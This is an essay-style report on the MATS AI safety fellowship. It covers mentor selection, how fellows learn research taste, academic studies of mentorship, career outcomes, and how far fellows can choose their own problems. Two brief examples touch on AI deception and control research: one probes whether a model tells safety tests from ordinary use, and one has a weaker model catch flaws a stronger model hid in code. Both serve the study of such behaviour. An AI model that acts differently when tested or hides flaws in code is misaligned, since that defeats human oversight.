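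In an online debate before the winter 2026 program, a critic accused MATS of having "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment, and of taking on many new ones whose problems were easy and useless. The critic thought that it was very difficult to get other people to work on the right problem, because they tend to switch to an easier one, and that MATS had let this happen on a large scale.

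The accusation turned out to concern two theory-minded mentors. Kidd replied that both did important research and that the decision had been tough. He said it drew on the selection committee, which included experts in the mentors' field, and on feedback from past fellows. One mentor had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. Both received a lot of support from PIBBSS, another fellowship program, and Kidd had offered to help them hire.

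The critic then confirmed that Kidd had the right two people in mind, admitted to knowing none of the details, and described the original comment as low-effort criticism without argument. The critic also called MATS the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered and thought that it supported good research overall. They said most of their disagreement with Kidd was about things they thought most of the alignment field was getting wrong. But they did not accept the committee as an excuse, and said MATS should defend the research it prioritizes on the merits, which they acknowledged Kidd and his colleagues were happy to do.

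The original charge was too strong, since Abram Demski's stream on the theory of agents and ARC's stream were both part of MATS in summer 2026. Complaints from fellows can also be a good reason to drop a mentor, whatever their subject, because someone who spends three months as an engineering assistant may learn little about research. But an area with only a handful of mentors can lose much of its capacity when MATS drops two of them, even for good reasons.

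The critic is right about the committee. MATS decides who advises it, where to set the cut-offs, and how much to favor variety over high ratings. Those decisions affect which research gets done, so MATS remains responsible for its priorities even when it follows expert advice.

### The portfolio and what it leaves out

One person considering MATS had no PhD, coding skills or background in AI, and wanted to think about the nature of intelligence. They hoped for a stream where they could think, write, face criticism and start again until they found a thesis worth pursuing. Most mentors seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses instead, and the person was unsure about applying.

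MATS may still have had something suitable for the applicant. In the same discussion, a MATS mentor said they had just selected fellows who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole program without much pressure to produce anything visible. The mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 doing much the same, and believed it had encouraged deeper thinking about AI safety later. The applicant might have been a good fit for that stream, or might not have gotten in. Either way, the opportunity depended on one mentor's unusual preferences.

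MATS defends its approach by saying that it supports a portfolio of research agendas. It looks for advisors with different perspectives and reserves some mentor places for applicants who would add variety. Kidd acknowledges a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors, and says the share of fellows who are strong Connectors, who open new lines of work, seems to have fallen. He thinks the number of strong Connectors has generally risen, because the program has grown and MATS considers research diversity when it selects mentors. This is plausible, but it is his impression, and he gave no counts.

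The figures for summer 2026 suggest that theory had more good applicants than places. Of the 2,203 people who applied, 687 selected the theory track. MATS reports that mentors ranked 75 of them and 36 received offers, just under half. On the empirical track, 107 of the 147 ranked applicants received offers, nearly three quarters. The comparison is rough because applicants could select several tracks, so some of the 36 may have joined empirical streams. But if it is accurate, accepting more theory mentors or giving the existing ones more places would have let more people work on theory without lowering the mentors' standards much.

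Choosing mentors with varied agendas keeps a program from depending on a single agenda, which is sensible when its staff can't judge every subfield. But the program can only include agendas that already have a senior researcher with the time and inclination to mentor, and enough standing to earn good ratings. If nobody senior is working on the most important question in alignment yet, no one will apply to mentor work on it, and varying the mix of mentors won't help.

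## What an apprentice learns from a mentor about choosing problems

A newcomer who joins a stream gives up much of the choice of what to study. The usual defense is that newcomers aren't yet good at choosing and learn fastest by working closely with someone who is. If so, spending a few months on a mentor's question prepares a fellow to find better questions later.

### Why taste is hard to learn alone

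Experienced researchers can't write down everything they know about choosing problems. Harriet Zuckerman, a sociologist who studied American Nobel laureates, called this knowledge tacit. People tend to pick it up informally and face to face. According to *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020), it can include how to choose a problem, frame a question and present a result.

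One researcher who often mentors beginners in interpretability says a good experimental design feels clean, while a bad one leaves a shifting sense of doubt as other explanations for the result keep coming to mind. A beginner can't copy that feeling from a paper. But the researcher thinks people learn most of their taste rather than being born with it. Some of it is ordinary knowledge of how models work and what others have tried, which a beginner can get by reading.

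Beginners can learn the rest through practice, but slowly. They can find out within hours whether an experiment runs, but may need months to find out whether the idea behind it was good. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), interpretability researcher Chris Olah points out that researchers therefore get feedback on their taste only a few times a year.

Researchers also leave most of their ideas untested. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, kept a log of the paper ideas he thought good enough to write down, and pursued only about one in five. A researcher who works this way usually learns whether the other four were any good only if someone else tries them. Olah recommends watching for this. He admits that seeing someone else publish your idea can be uncomfortable, but it gives you feedback on the idea without your having to test it.

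### How a mentor speeds this up

Olah's first exercise is to write down a list of research ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. A rating is less reliable than the result of a finished project, but it takes minutes instead of months. A fellow who brings five ideas to each of twelve weekly meetings gets sixty ratings in the time it takes to do one project. Some will be wrong, but together they can still teach the fellow more than the project's result would, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction.

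How much the fellow learns depends on how they use the answers. The interpretability mentor advises people to predict their own mentor's answer before asking, and to look closely at any wrong guesses. They should then restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they missed. The reasons matter more than the verdict because a fellow who knows why one idea was rejected can apply that reason to the next.

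Beginners also need someone to reject their plans. The same mentor says that many start out far too attached to flawed ideas and respond badly to criticism, and that watching a few exciting ideas fail helps a lot. The mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute instead didn't know when to change approach. A mentor could have helped with either problem.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah distinguishes taste from technique, the skill of carrying out research. He thinks people learn technique best by working side by side, for example by writing code together, which passes on a lot that is hard to communicate in other ways. A mentor who sees a fellow for only an hour a week has little time for this, so such short meetings are probably better for teaching taste than technique.

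### A meeting that changes a project

Suppose a fellow wants to know whether a language model internally distinguishes safety tests from ordinary use. The fellow has collected 500 prompts of each kind, recorded the model's internal activity on each, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on that activity. The probe is right 94 percent of the time on prompts it hasn't seen. At the fourth weekly meeting, the fellow proposes to spend the next month repeating the experiment on five more models.

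The mentor asks where the prompts came from and guesses that the test prompts are longer and more neatly formatted than the ordinary ones. If so, a classifier that sees only length and punctuation should do nearly as well as the probe. The mentor predicts that this classifier will score at least 85 percent and advises the fellow to check before working on the five models.

The check takes an afternoon, and the simple classifier scores 91 percent, so the probe may have detected little more than formatting. The month's work would have repeated that mistake on five models. The fellow instead spends two weeks writing pairs of prompts that match in length and layout and differ only in whether they contain signs of a test.

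The fellow might have learned the same lesson from a reviewer several months later. Instead, the fellow learned it in a day, along with a reason that applies to any experiment with probes. The fellow also saw an experienced person make a prediction that could have been wrong. But nobody at the meeting asked whether it was worth studying how models recognize tests; the mentor had decided that before the fellow arrived.

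### Taste within an agenda and between agendas

At that meeting, the fellow practiced taste within an agenda, the ability to judge which experiment to run next, whether a surprising result deserves attention, and when to drop a line of work. A research lead also needs taste between agendas, the ability to judge which agenda deserves years of effort or whether to start a new one.

A fellow working on a mentor's project practices choosing problems within an agenda nearly every week, but gets much less practice at choosing between agendas, because someone else has already made that choice and its results take years to appear. Researchers were still testing how well debate works eight years after Irving and colleagues proposed it, so nobody could have learned in twelve weeks whether choosing that agenda was a good decision.

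Mentors are also less reliable judges of new agendas. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers are a little like investors. They can work on what everyone agrees is important, or try to "beat the market" by working on something that most of their community undervalues. He bet that people could understand the inside of a neural network with enough effort, and he said that most others weren't making that bet. A student who asked a typical machine-learning professor to rate that idea might well have gotten a low score and learned the wrong lesson. Experts tend to err in the same direction on ideas like this, so asking more experts doesn't help much.

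Some researchers think beginners should ignore their mentors. Christian Szegedy, whose comments Olah reproduces, said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Sergey Gorbunov advised students not to listen to established researchers, who have agendas of their own, but noted that the same argument could be used against his own advice. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere are less likely to be giving advice. He also suspected that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

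Working within an agenda can still prepare someone to judge between agendas. Olah warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before having any hands-on experience, and suggests helping with someone else's project first. The fellow in the example above now knows how easily a probe can mislead, and so can better judge how far to trust any agenda that relies on probes. It is uncertain how well such lessons carry over. The interpretability mentor believes that improving one kind of research judgment often helps with others, but also that taste often translates poorly between fields.

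A mentor can teach a fellow something about choosing agendas by talking about it. Olah suggests asking researchers why they work on their problems and how they see the larger picture. Preetum Nakkiran, whom he quotes, observes that papers almost never contain this information. A fellow could also ask what else the mentor considered and what result would make them give up the agenda. These questions would take perhaps two of the twelve meetings, but a fellow in a hurry to finish a paper may never ask them.

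In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, fellows reported an average gain in research taste of 1.35 points out of 10, compared with 1.53 for technical depth and 1.93 for breadth of knowledge. This fits the view that taste is slower to learn, though the differences are small and people are poor judges of their own improvement. MATS's definition of taste also mixes smaller choices, such as which sub-questions to investigate, with larger ones, such as when to abandon a line of research. Giving fellows the admissions test of research taste again when they finish would be a better check.

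### Protégés who leave their mentors' topics

Nobody seems to have followed alignment fellows long enough to see what their mentors taught them about choosing problems. Better evidence comes from academic science, where Ma and colleagues traced 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. These scientists published almost 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017.

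Famous professors attract stronger students, so comparing their students with those of obscure professors would mean little. Ma and colleagues therefore grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. For that mentor, they counted only the protégés who graduated before the prize. They reasoned that the mentor already had the skill to do prizewinning research, but that students couldn't yet see it and so couldn't have chosen the mentor for it.

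The protégés of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely as the other protégés to win prizes, and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. The ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4 after Ma and colleagues controlled for other differences, such as the protégé's citations and collaborators. These adjusted figures could be too low, since a good mentor may well increase a protégé's citations, and controlling for citations would then hide part of the mentor's effect.

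Protégés also did better when they worked on different topics from their mentors. In the regression, each 0.1-point increase on the study's topic dissimilarity scale went with about 20 percent higher odds of winning a prize. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a protégé's papers coauthored with the mentor went with about 24 percent lower odds, though the paper's text gives an effect roughly half as large. Ma and colleagues suggest that protégés acquire tacit skills from a mentor and then apply them to new subjects. Brian Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that it is up to the mentee to "branch out".

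*What does a great mentor actually give you?* (2026), a blog post about the study, goes further and calls the usual advice to do what your mentor does "close to backwards". That is too strong, because independence could just as easily be a result of success as a cause of it. A scientist who leaves research soon after a doctorate will have written most of their papers with their adviser, while one who stays for forty years will have written many more with other people and had time to take up new topics.

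A later study by a team that includes Ma also points to a more moderate conclusion. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, used half a million mentorship records from chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each mentor and mentee, they built a network of papers, linked any two that later papers cited together, and treated the clusters as topics. They then calculated the share of the mentee's topics that were new. A mentee with three topics in common with the mentor and one new one would score a quarter.

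Most elite mentees (the top 20 percent by citations) worked on their mentors' topics and also started new ones. They were less likely than mentees in general to work only on their mentors' topics, and slightly less likely to work only on new ones. Xing and colleagues found that long-term impact was highest for mentees whose work was moderately distant from their mentors'. Elite mentees were also especially likely to take up topics their mentors had worked on less.

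This pattern is encouraging for mentor-led fellowships because it suggests that people can start in a mentor's area and still find their own. But it may be partly an artifact, since people who publish more papers tend to cover more topics and so have more chances to fall into both categories. The study is a preprint, and it is not an independent replication of the 2020 paper because the two share an author and a general approach.

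### Trainees with dissimilar mentors

A newcomer might also learn to find problems by combining what two mentors know. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, collected 18,856 trios of a trainee, a doctoral mentor and a postdoctoral mentor in the life sciences. Most of the trainees were in neuroscience. Software summarized the abstracts of each person's papers as a list of 400 numbers, and the researchers measured how closely two people's lists matched, leaving out papers the two had written together.

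Liénard and colleagues counted trainees as having continued in academia if they later trained at least one student or postdoc. About 60 percent never did. Those who did tended to have mentors whose work was dissimilar, while their own work resembled that of both mentors. The researchers call this intellectual synthesis.

The effect is fairly small compared with that of the mentors' own records. When the researchers tested 12 possible predictors, the similarity of the two mentors improved the model's fit about a fifth as much as the number of people the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade. In the final model, which had usable data for only 2,109 of the sets, each additional trainee per decade raised the odds of continuing by 8.9 percent. A trainee's similarity to the doctoral mentor did not improve the model's fit. The evidence that trainees combined their mentors' ideas, rather than just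 having two different mentors, therefore comes mostly from the simpler comparisons.

Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, tested a similar idea on more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. PhD students with several supervisors did better than those with one. But when the supervisors had diverse expertise, students were more likely both to train many students of their own and to train none. Wuestman and colleagues call this a high-risk, high-gain strategy, since combining unrelated expertise often fails. By contrast, Liénard and colleagues had found that dissimilar mentors made a trainee less likely to train nobody. The difference could come from the fields studied, or from having supervisors at the same time rather than one after another.

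Someone with a doctorate in physics or neuroscience who joins an alignment stream is in much the same position as these trainees. MATS's scoring for summer 2026 put such people at a disadvantage if their experience was far from the stream's subject. If Wuestman and colleagues are right, this makes a cohort more reliable but less likely to produce an unusual success. However, training students is a poor measure of originality, especially in alignment, where many good researchers work at companies and never supervise a doctorate.

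The studies also seem to disagree about staying close to a mentor. Liénard and colleagues found that trainees whose work resembled their postdoctoral mentor's were more likely to remain in academia, and this held even when the comparison included papers written after the training ended. Ma and colleagues found that protégés whose work moved away from their mentor's won more prizes. These findings could both be true, since staying employed as a scientist is different from winning prizes. A fellow who needs a job next year and hopes to start a research agenda in ten years may have reason to stay close to a mentor's work at first and move away later.

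### Selection, and the difference between years and weeks

The study can't establish that having a future prizewinner as a mentor "really helped you across a spectrum of measures", as Uzzi told Chemistry World. Matching mentors on 11 measures makes their students more comparable, and Ma and colleagues found that the two groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities. But students choose mentors after talking to them, and mentors choose students after reading their work. A scientist with unusually good taste in problems may also be unusually good at choosing students, and may later be able to nominate them for prizes.

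Ma and colleagues wrote that assigning students to mentors at random is impossible because it could harm careers. A fellowship could come closer to random assignment, since MATS already turns away some applicants whom mentors have ranked. If MATS chose randomly among applicants whom a mentor considered about equally good, it could compare those it accepted with those it rejected and learn more about what mentoring does than it could from another survey.

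Everyone in these studies had a mentor, so the studies don't show how people would do without one, or with only their peers to teach them. Research on mentoring in general suggests that the benefit is modest. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence*, a paper on mentoring for female undergraduates, cites a meta-analysis of 166 studies in which mentored students did slightly better academically than unmentored ones. The average correlation was 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4 percent of the variation in results. Most of those students were presumably not learning to choose research problems.

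Academic training also lasts far longer than a fellowship. A doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, for five years has 225 hours of meetings. A MATS fellow has 10 to 12 hours in the main program, and perhaps 25 to 50 more in the extension phase if the meetings continue. The doctoral student probably sees several projects through, including some that fail, and learns how other researchers receive them. A fellow usually sees one project through, and may leave before anyone outside the program has responded to it. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 28 percent of fellows already had a PhD or were working on one, though most of them developed their research taste in another field.

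The benefits of a good mentor may take a long time to appear, even after years of training. The future prizewinners' protégés had weaker records than the others for about ten years after graduation, with 28 citations a year compared with 37, and pulled ahead only after that. A comparison at five years would have made the future prizewinners look like the worse mentors.

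## Why fellows may end up extending their mentors' work

A fellow who spends three months on a mentor's question may keep working on that mentor's agenda for years, and there are at least four possible reasons. The mentor may have picked someone who already shared their interests. The fellow may have adopted the mentor's assumptions without examining them. A short program rewards projects that a fellow can finish and show quickly, and most of those build on existing work. Finally, the best job available afterwards may be in the mentor's organization or area.

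The right remedy depends on the cause. If selection explains most of the pattern, many fellows would have extended somebody's agenda anyway, and giving them more freedom during the fellowship would change little. If job prospects explain it, the effect of that freedom would last only until fellows started applying for work.

### Selection for fit

For summer 2026, MATS cut an applicant's research score by up to 40 percent if their experience was far from the streams they had applied to. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* checks this discount against mentors' choices on the empirical track, where they ranked 65 of 480 applicants. No other discount it tried predicted the rankings noticeably better. The weights that best fitted the rankings gave research skill, adjusted for relevance, about 57 percent of the total, compared with 50 percent in MATS's formula.

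The analysis calls the discounts "essentially optimal", but this only means that they match mentors' choices, not that people with closely related experience do better research. The analysis also includes no test without the discount for distant experience, so it can't show how much mentors cared about fit.

MATS also selects partly on opinion. Applicants in 2026 ranked a set of AI risks and, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking matched a reference ranking. The aim, a sensible one, was to find people who want to work on AI safety for the right reasons. But a newcomer with an unusual view of which risks matter most would lose points, and might also be more likely than average to start an unusual agenda.

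In a 2024 discussion of the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, an organizer said that fellows generally wanted to continue with their current agendas, and that this might be unsurprising given how much selection they had gone through to work on them. In that cohort, 44 percent of fellows worked on interpretability and 8 percent on agent foundations. A commenter replied that the cohort's interests were a product of the program's design, and that MATS could choose people with other interests if it wanted to. Both points seem right. If fellows extend their mentors' work mainly because of selection rather than mentoring, MATS is still responsible for whom it admits.

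### Deference to the mentor

MATS responded to the charge of deference in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (2023). MATS said it told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor sees the problem without treating that view as settled. Its seminars included speakers with opposing views. Fellows usually shared an office with their own stream, so MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups. A month into the in-person phase, each fellow submitted a research plan describing the danger their project addressed and how it would help. Several fellows switched mentors when their interests diverged.

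The switches are the best evidence that fellows could disagree with a mentor and act on it, although MATS didn't say how many there were. The research plan is a weaker safeguard, because a fellow can fill it in with the mentor's reasons. One former fellow also complained that the plan and a five-minute talk had taken quite a bit of research time.

That complaint comes from a survey that MATS ran in 2024 among alumni of its first four programs. Seventy-two people, or 46 percent, replied. Of these, 82 percent said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of the value, compared with 72 percent for mentorship. This gives some support to MATS's argument that fellows learn from many people besides their mentor. However, one respondent most valued "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which is downloading in MATS's terms. The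 published results don't show how often alumni came to disagree with what they had downloaded.

Some of these safeguards have since weakened. Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that discussion groups were now only occasional, though the seminars continued and fellows had many chances to mix with other streams. He also said that MATS put little emphasis on breadth of knowledge when selecting fellows, mostly because mentors didn't necessarily want it, which might be a weakness if MATS didn't then help fellows build it. In an online debate a few months earlier, he wrote that workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy drew low engagement. One commenter suspected that this would be hard to fix while fellows had to compete for extension funding. If so, work on their mentors' projects is keeping fellows from sessions meant to make them question their mentors.

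### A deadline and something to show for it

In the same debate, a MATS mentor said that even if a mentor would like a fellow to spend the program thinking carefully, the fellow's career will benefit most from a project that other people can see and judge. This mentor had picked fellows willing to sit and think, as the mentor had done in 2017 as an intern under the AI safety researcher Owain Evans. The internship had produced little besides some blog posts, and the mentor admitted that it was hard to know how much it had contributed to deeper thinking later.

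The mentor also looked quickly around the poster session of a recent MATS cohort and thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow. The mentor acknowledged that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months.

A fellow who follows the 2017 example now takes a bigger risk. Kidd said on the podcast that the field has become so competitive that fellows who leave MATS without a strong piece of work often struggle. Employers want to see a paper or similar work with the applicant's name on it, and a reference from someone they trust. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS found that over 60 percent of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. Anthropic also wants its fellows to produce public work such as a paper, and over 65 percent have published something from their fellowship.

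Pressure to publish favors existing agendas because they save time. An established line of research comes with code, datasets, earlier results to compare against, and readers who already know why the question matters. Suppose a fellow has twelve weeks and needs four to write up and present the work. The fellow can spend most of the other eight on experiments if the question comes from a mentor, but only three if formulating a new question takes five. The fellow then also has to persuade readers that the new question matters.

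Work done quickly can still be original. The Anthropic fellows who discovered subliminal learning had only months, and their result surprised people. But they could test their idea with experiments soon after they had it. A researcher whose idea needs a year of thought before anyone can test it would have had nothing to present at the end of the program.

MATS's extension phase eases this pressure by giving most fellows at least six more months. According to MATS's retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, mentors were less involved during that phase, and MATS expected fellows to work more independently. Fellows are therefore most likely to move away from a mentor's question during the extension. Many probably don't, because they already have a half-finished project, and finishing it is the surest way to get a paper.

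### Jobs near the mentor

Organizations with few experienced supervisors can't risk many bad hires. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that they therefore rely mainly on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who has. A fellowship gives mentors this experience with a candidate. The MATS organizer in the 2024 discussion counted it as a benefit that senior researchers on safety teams could watch a fellow work for up to six and a half months before hiring them.

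Some mentors recruit openly in this way. Evans, who now directs the research group Truthful AI, recommends the Astra Fellowship on his website as a good way to join his team, and expects to offer some fellows full-time positions. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was about to pause a PhD and join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic. Hubinger was a MATS mentor for years, but it is unclear from the survey whether he had mentored this person.

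The clearest figure comes from Anthropic's fellowship, where more than 35 percent of past fellows later joined the company full time. If that rate held for all of the more than 200 participants so far, at least 70 would have joined, but Anthropic's own page doesn't give the number of fellows in those past cohorts or how many joined their mentor's team. Anthropic's mentors work on subjects ranging from interpretability to the welfare of AI models, so a fellow could join the company and still leave the mentor's agenda. The figure is good evidence that fellows often go on to work on the host's priorities, but weaker evidence that they extend a particular mentor's work.

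Fellows may also choose projects with a future employer in mind, whether or not they get the job. Most fellows in MATS's spring 2024 extension hoped to join a frontier AI company. By that December, MATS had found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and had done so, while 22 percent of the fellows were pursuing a PhD and 17 percent had not found employment. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter suggested that people want to work at AI companies because they like the research there, but also take up that research because they want to work there.

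MATS alumni credited several other benefits more often than a reference from their mentor. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked how the program had contributed to their later success. Thirty-two people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a mentor's reference. (The written summary puts connections ahead of skills, which contradicts the counts.) The 123 respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average. Even so, better skills would help someone work on any agenda, while a mentor's reference probably counts most with people who know the mentor's work.

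### What the career figures count

MATS and Anthropic each publish figures on where their fellows go, but they count different groups and different outcomes.

| Source | Group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programs (46 percent replied) | 49 percent working or interning on alignment or control; 29 percent doing alignment research independently |
| MATS, call for applications to its ninth program | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 80 percent working on AI safety or security |
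| Kidd, January 2026 | All 446 fellows | 80 percent in AI safety jobs, including independent researchers with grants |
| Anthropic | Fellows from past cohorts | Over 35 percent working on safety at Anthropic full time |

The 2024 survey's results are the most uncertain because more than half of the alumni didn't reply. It got 72 replies, a 46 percent response rate, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of those who replied, 78 percent were working on alignment, either for an organization or independently. The share among all alumni would be 36 percent if none of the others were working on alignment and 90 percent if all of them were. The true share is probably well inside that range, since people who leave a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, but some who didn't reply were surely just busy. One respondent worked on AI capabilities, as did two more alumni who replied too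 late to be included in the statistics.

The two 80 percent figures have different denominators. MATS's figure covers only people who finished before 2025 and so had time to find work, while Kidd's covers everyone who had been through the program, including recent finishers. He first described the 80 percent as having permanent jobs, then explained that some were independent researchers living on grants. Kidd may have been rounding, because MATS also wrote in its call for summer 2026 that "about 80%" of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security (and that around 10 percent had co-founded start-ups).

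Even the lower estimates suggest that these programs bring a good number of people into the field, though some would have entered it anyway. But the figures don't distinguish an alumnus who works on a mentor's agenda for five years from one who starts a new agenda. The 29 percent who worked independently in 2024 weren't necessarily setting their own agendas, because a person can work independently on somebody else's question.

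In the comments that MATS published from the 2024 survey, one former fellow was trying to turn an idea from the program into a PhD project. Another had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quicker ones, especially those that connected with other people's research. A third was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. MATS selected these comments, so they don't show how common each path was.

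### The 2025 dispute over fellows' quality

The online debate in 2025 also covered whether MATS fellows were getting better. Kidd had written that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. A critic who was interested in hiring fellows replied that the typical fellow had obviously been getting worse. The critic claimed that by the end of a program, half of the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all".

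Kidd said this didn't match his experience. He pointed to mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test, all of which he said had consistently increased. He agreed that, compared with three years earlier, the average fellow probably spent much more time on experiments relative to reading about strategy, and he thought this was good. The critic suspected that ratings had gone up because more mentors were looking mainly for skill in machine learning. Kidd replied that this was basically correct and he saw it as "a feature, not a bug".

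By this point they disagreed more about what makes a good fellow than about what the fellows were like. The critic thought growing organizations were pushing MATS to train people who carry out research, when the field also needs people with the judgment to lead. Kidd thought MATS's mentors, including most of the technical ones the critic admired, cared mainly about research ability and believed people could learn strategy and taste on the job. The critic partly agreed about taste but was very worried about recruiting people who didn't care deeply about the danger.

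Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth programs gave a more mixed account. They had met excellent people in the eighth but remembered being impressed more often in the fourth, and guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The fourth had also included more very incompetent people. They thought the critic's claim was "sadly somewhat true", because a few people in the eighth seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but said that most were very concerned about it. Another commenter argued that people who had cared about AI safety for years had mostly applied to the early cohorts, so later and larger cohorts would naturally contain a smaller share of them.

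Mentors' ratings support neither side very well. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings of 7.20 out of 10 for summer 2024, 7.34 for the following winter and 7.16 for summer 2025. These were the three most recent completed cohorts at the time of the debate, and their averages neither rose nor fell steadily. The average for winter 2026 was higher, at 7.52, but mentors change between cohorts and some may rate more generously than others.

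The ratings also can't show whether fellows understood the arguments for AI risk. Mentors rate fellows separately on their skill in their subject, their ability to carry out research, their knowledge of AI safety, and their commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that the four ratings tend to rise and fall together, with a single factor accounting for 60 to 69 percent of the variation. A high rating for knowledge of AI safety may therefore mostly reflect the mentor's general impression of the fellow. The coding test doesn't help either, because its scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings.

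MATS could easily test this directly by asking fellows, at the beginning and end of the program, to write a page on the main argument that AI threatens humanity and the best objection to it. Graders could score the pages without knowing which cohort each came from. A fellow can improve a mentor's experiment without knowing these arguments, but someone choosing between agendas needs to know what problem they are supposed to solve. If the critic is right about even a fifth of fellows, those fellows have to rely mostly on a mentor's judgment about what matters.

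In the same exchange, Kidd reported the impression that the share of strong Connectors has fallen while their number has risen. Both could easily be true, because MATS grew from 31 fellows in summer 2022 to a planned 120 in summer 2026, so the share could drop by almost three quarters without the number falling. The critic doubted that the three types captured the differences that matter.

A few fellows seem to have used a stream to pursue an idea of their own. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that several people had joined interpretability streams with their own theories of how to interpret models, and then saw them tried in practice. He also named Richard Ngo and, in the past, Hubinger as mentors especially suitable for Connectors. So joining a stream doesn't have to make someone an extender, but a handful of cases is too few to establish what usually happens.

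### Measuring how far alumni move from their mentors

None of this evidence shows how far alumni's later topics are from their mentors'. MATS could find out by tracking the applicants whom mentors wanted but had no room for. In summer 2026, about 63 people whom mentors had ranked went on a waiting list. Like the fellows, they appealed to the same mentors, but they joined those mentors' streams only if a place later opened up.

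Researchers would collect what people in both groups wrote before the program and four or five years later, excluding anything written with the mentor. Software could measure how similar each person's work was to the mentor's, much as Liénard and colleagues did for scientists. Readers who didn't know who had attended MATS would then decide whether each person's later work extended the mentor's agenda, extended someone else's, or began a new one. The readers are necessary because two papers on very different questions can use the same vocabulary.

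Suppose 45 percent of fellows ended up extending their mentor's agenda, and 40 percent of people on the waiting list did so too. Selection would then explain most of the pattern. If only 15 percent of the waiting list did, the fellowship itself would have a large effect worth explaining. Researchers could check whether the difference remained among alumni who worked far from their mentor's organization, and whether fellows who stayed on for an extension moved further from their mentor's agenda than those who didn't. They could also ask fellows midway through the program which of their mentor's assumptions they rejected, and see whether the answers predicted their later work.

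The comparison would have some flaws. Mentors give offers to the people they like best, so it would be fairest to compare those who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one. Some people on the waiting list would join other fellowships, perhaps with similar mentors, which would make the effect of mentoring look smaller than it is. People who joined AI companies might publish only part of their work. If the whole field changed topics, everyone would appear to have moved away from their mentor's work, so researchers would also need to measure how close each person's work was to other mentors' current work.

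Studying the 2026 cohort wouldn't give an answer until about 2030, but MATS already has application records, mentors' evaluations and publication lists for its 2024 participants. Two years is too short to tell whether someone has started a lasting agenda, though it may be long enough to see who is still working on their mentor's question.

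## Ways to give fellows ownership of their problem

Mentor-led programs already use several features meant to give fellows more say over their work. Programs tend to call all of these ownership, but only some affect who chooses the research question. Others mostly help a fellow work on a question that someone else chose.

### Six decisions in one project

Ownership covers at least six decisions: which question to study, what method to use, how to spend the money and computing time, when to stop or change direction, who gets credit as an author, and who keeps the project after the fellowship. A mentor can hand over some of these and keep the rest.

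Suppose a project tests whether a cheap language model can find flaws that a more capable model has hidden in code. In the assigned version, the mentor chose this question months before the fellow applied. The mentor's team already has 400 programs, half of them with a hidden flaw, and has settled how to prompt the cheap model. The fellow uses the team's computing account and asks before spending more than $1,000. By week five, the cheap model has caught 85 percent of the flaws but has also flagged 40 percent of the sound programs. The fellow suspects that people would soon stop reading its warnings, and wants to study that instead. The mentor is sympathetic but asks the fellow to finish the comparison because two colleagues are waiting for it. In week twelve, the fellow has a solid first-author draft. The code and data stay with the team, and another fellow will continue the work.

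In the version where the fellow owns the problem, the fellow arrives with the same question, which the mentor thinks is reasonable but would not have picked. The fellow writes 60 new programs and sets aside part of a personal budget to pay programmers to review the model's warnings. The fellow also decides in advance to drop the comparison if the model flags more than a quarter of the sound programs. In week three it flags 40 percent of them, so the fellow switches to studying how many false alarms reviewers will tolerate. The fellow settles the author list with the people who did the work, and will take the data and the new question to the next job. But by week twelve the fellow has results from only nine reviewers and no draft.

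The first fellow is in a better position to apply for jobs that winter. The second has practiced choosing a question and giving one up, and may have found something worth another year's work. Both noticed the same problem with false alarms, but only the second was free to pursue it. Authorship doesn't show this difference, because the first fellow is lead author of a paper on someone else's question.

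Most projects fall between the two. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors most commonly shaped their fellows' choice of project, while some assigned a topic or offered a list.

### Time to explore before choosing

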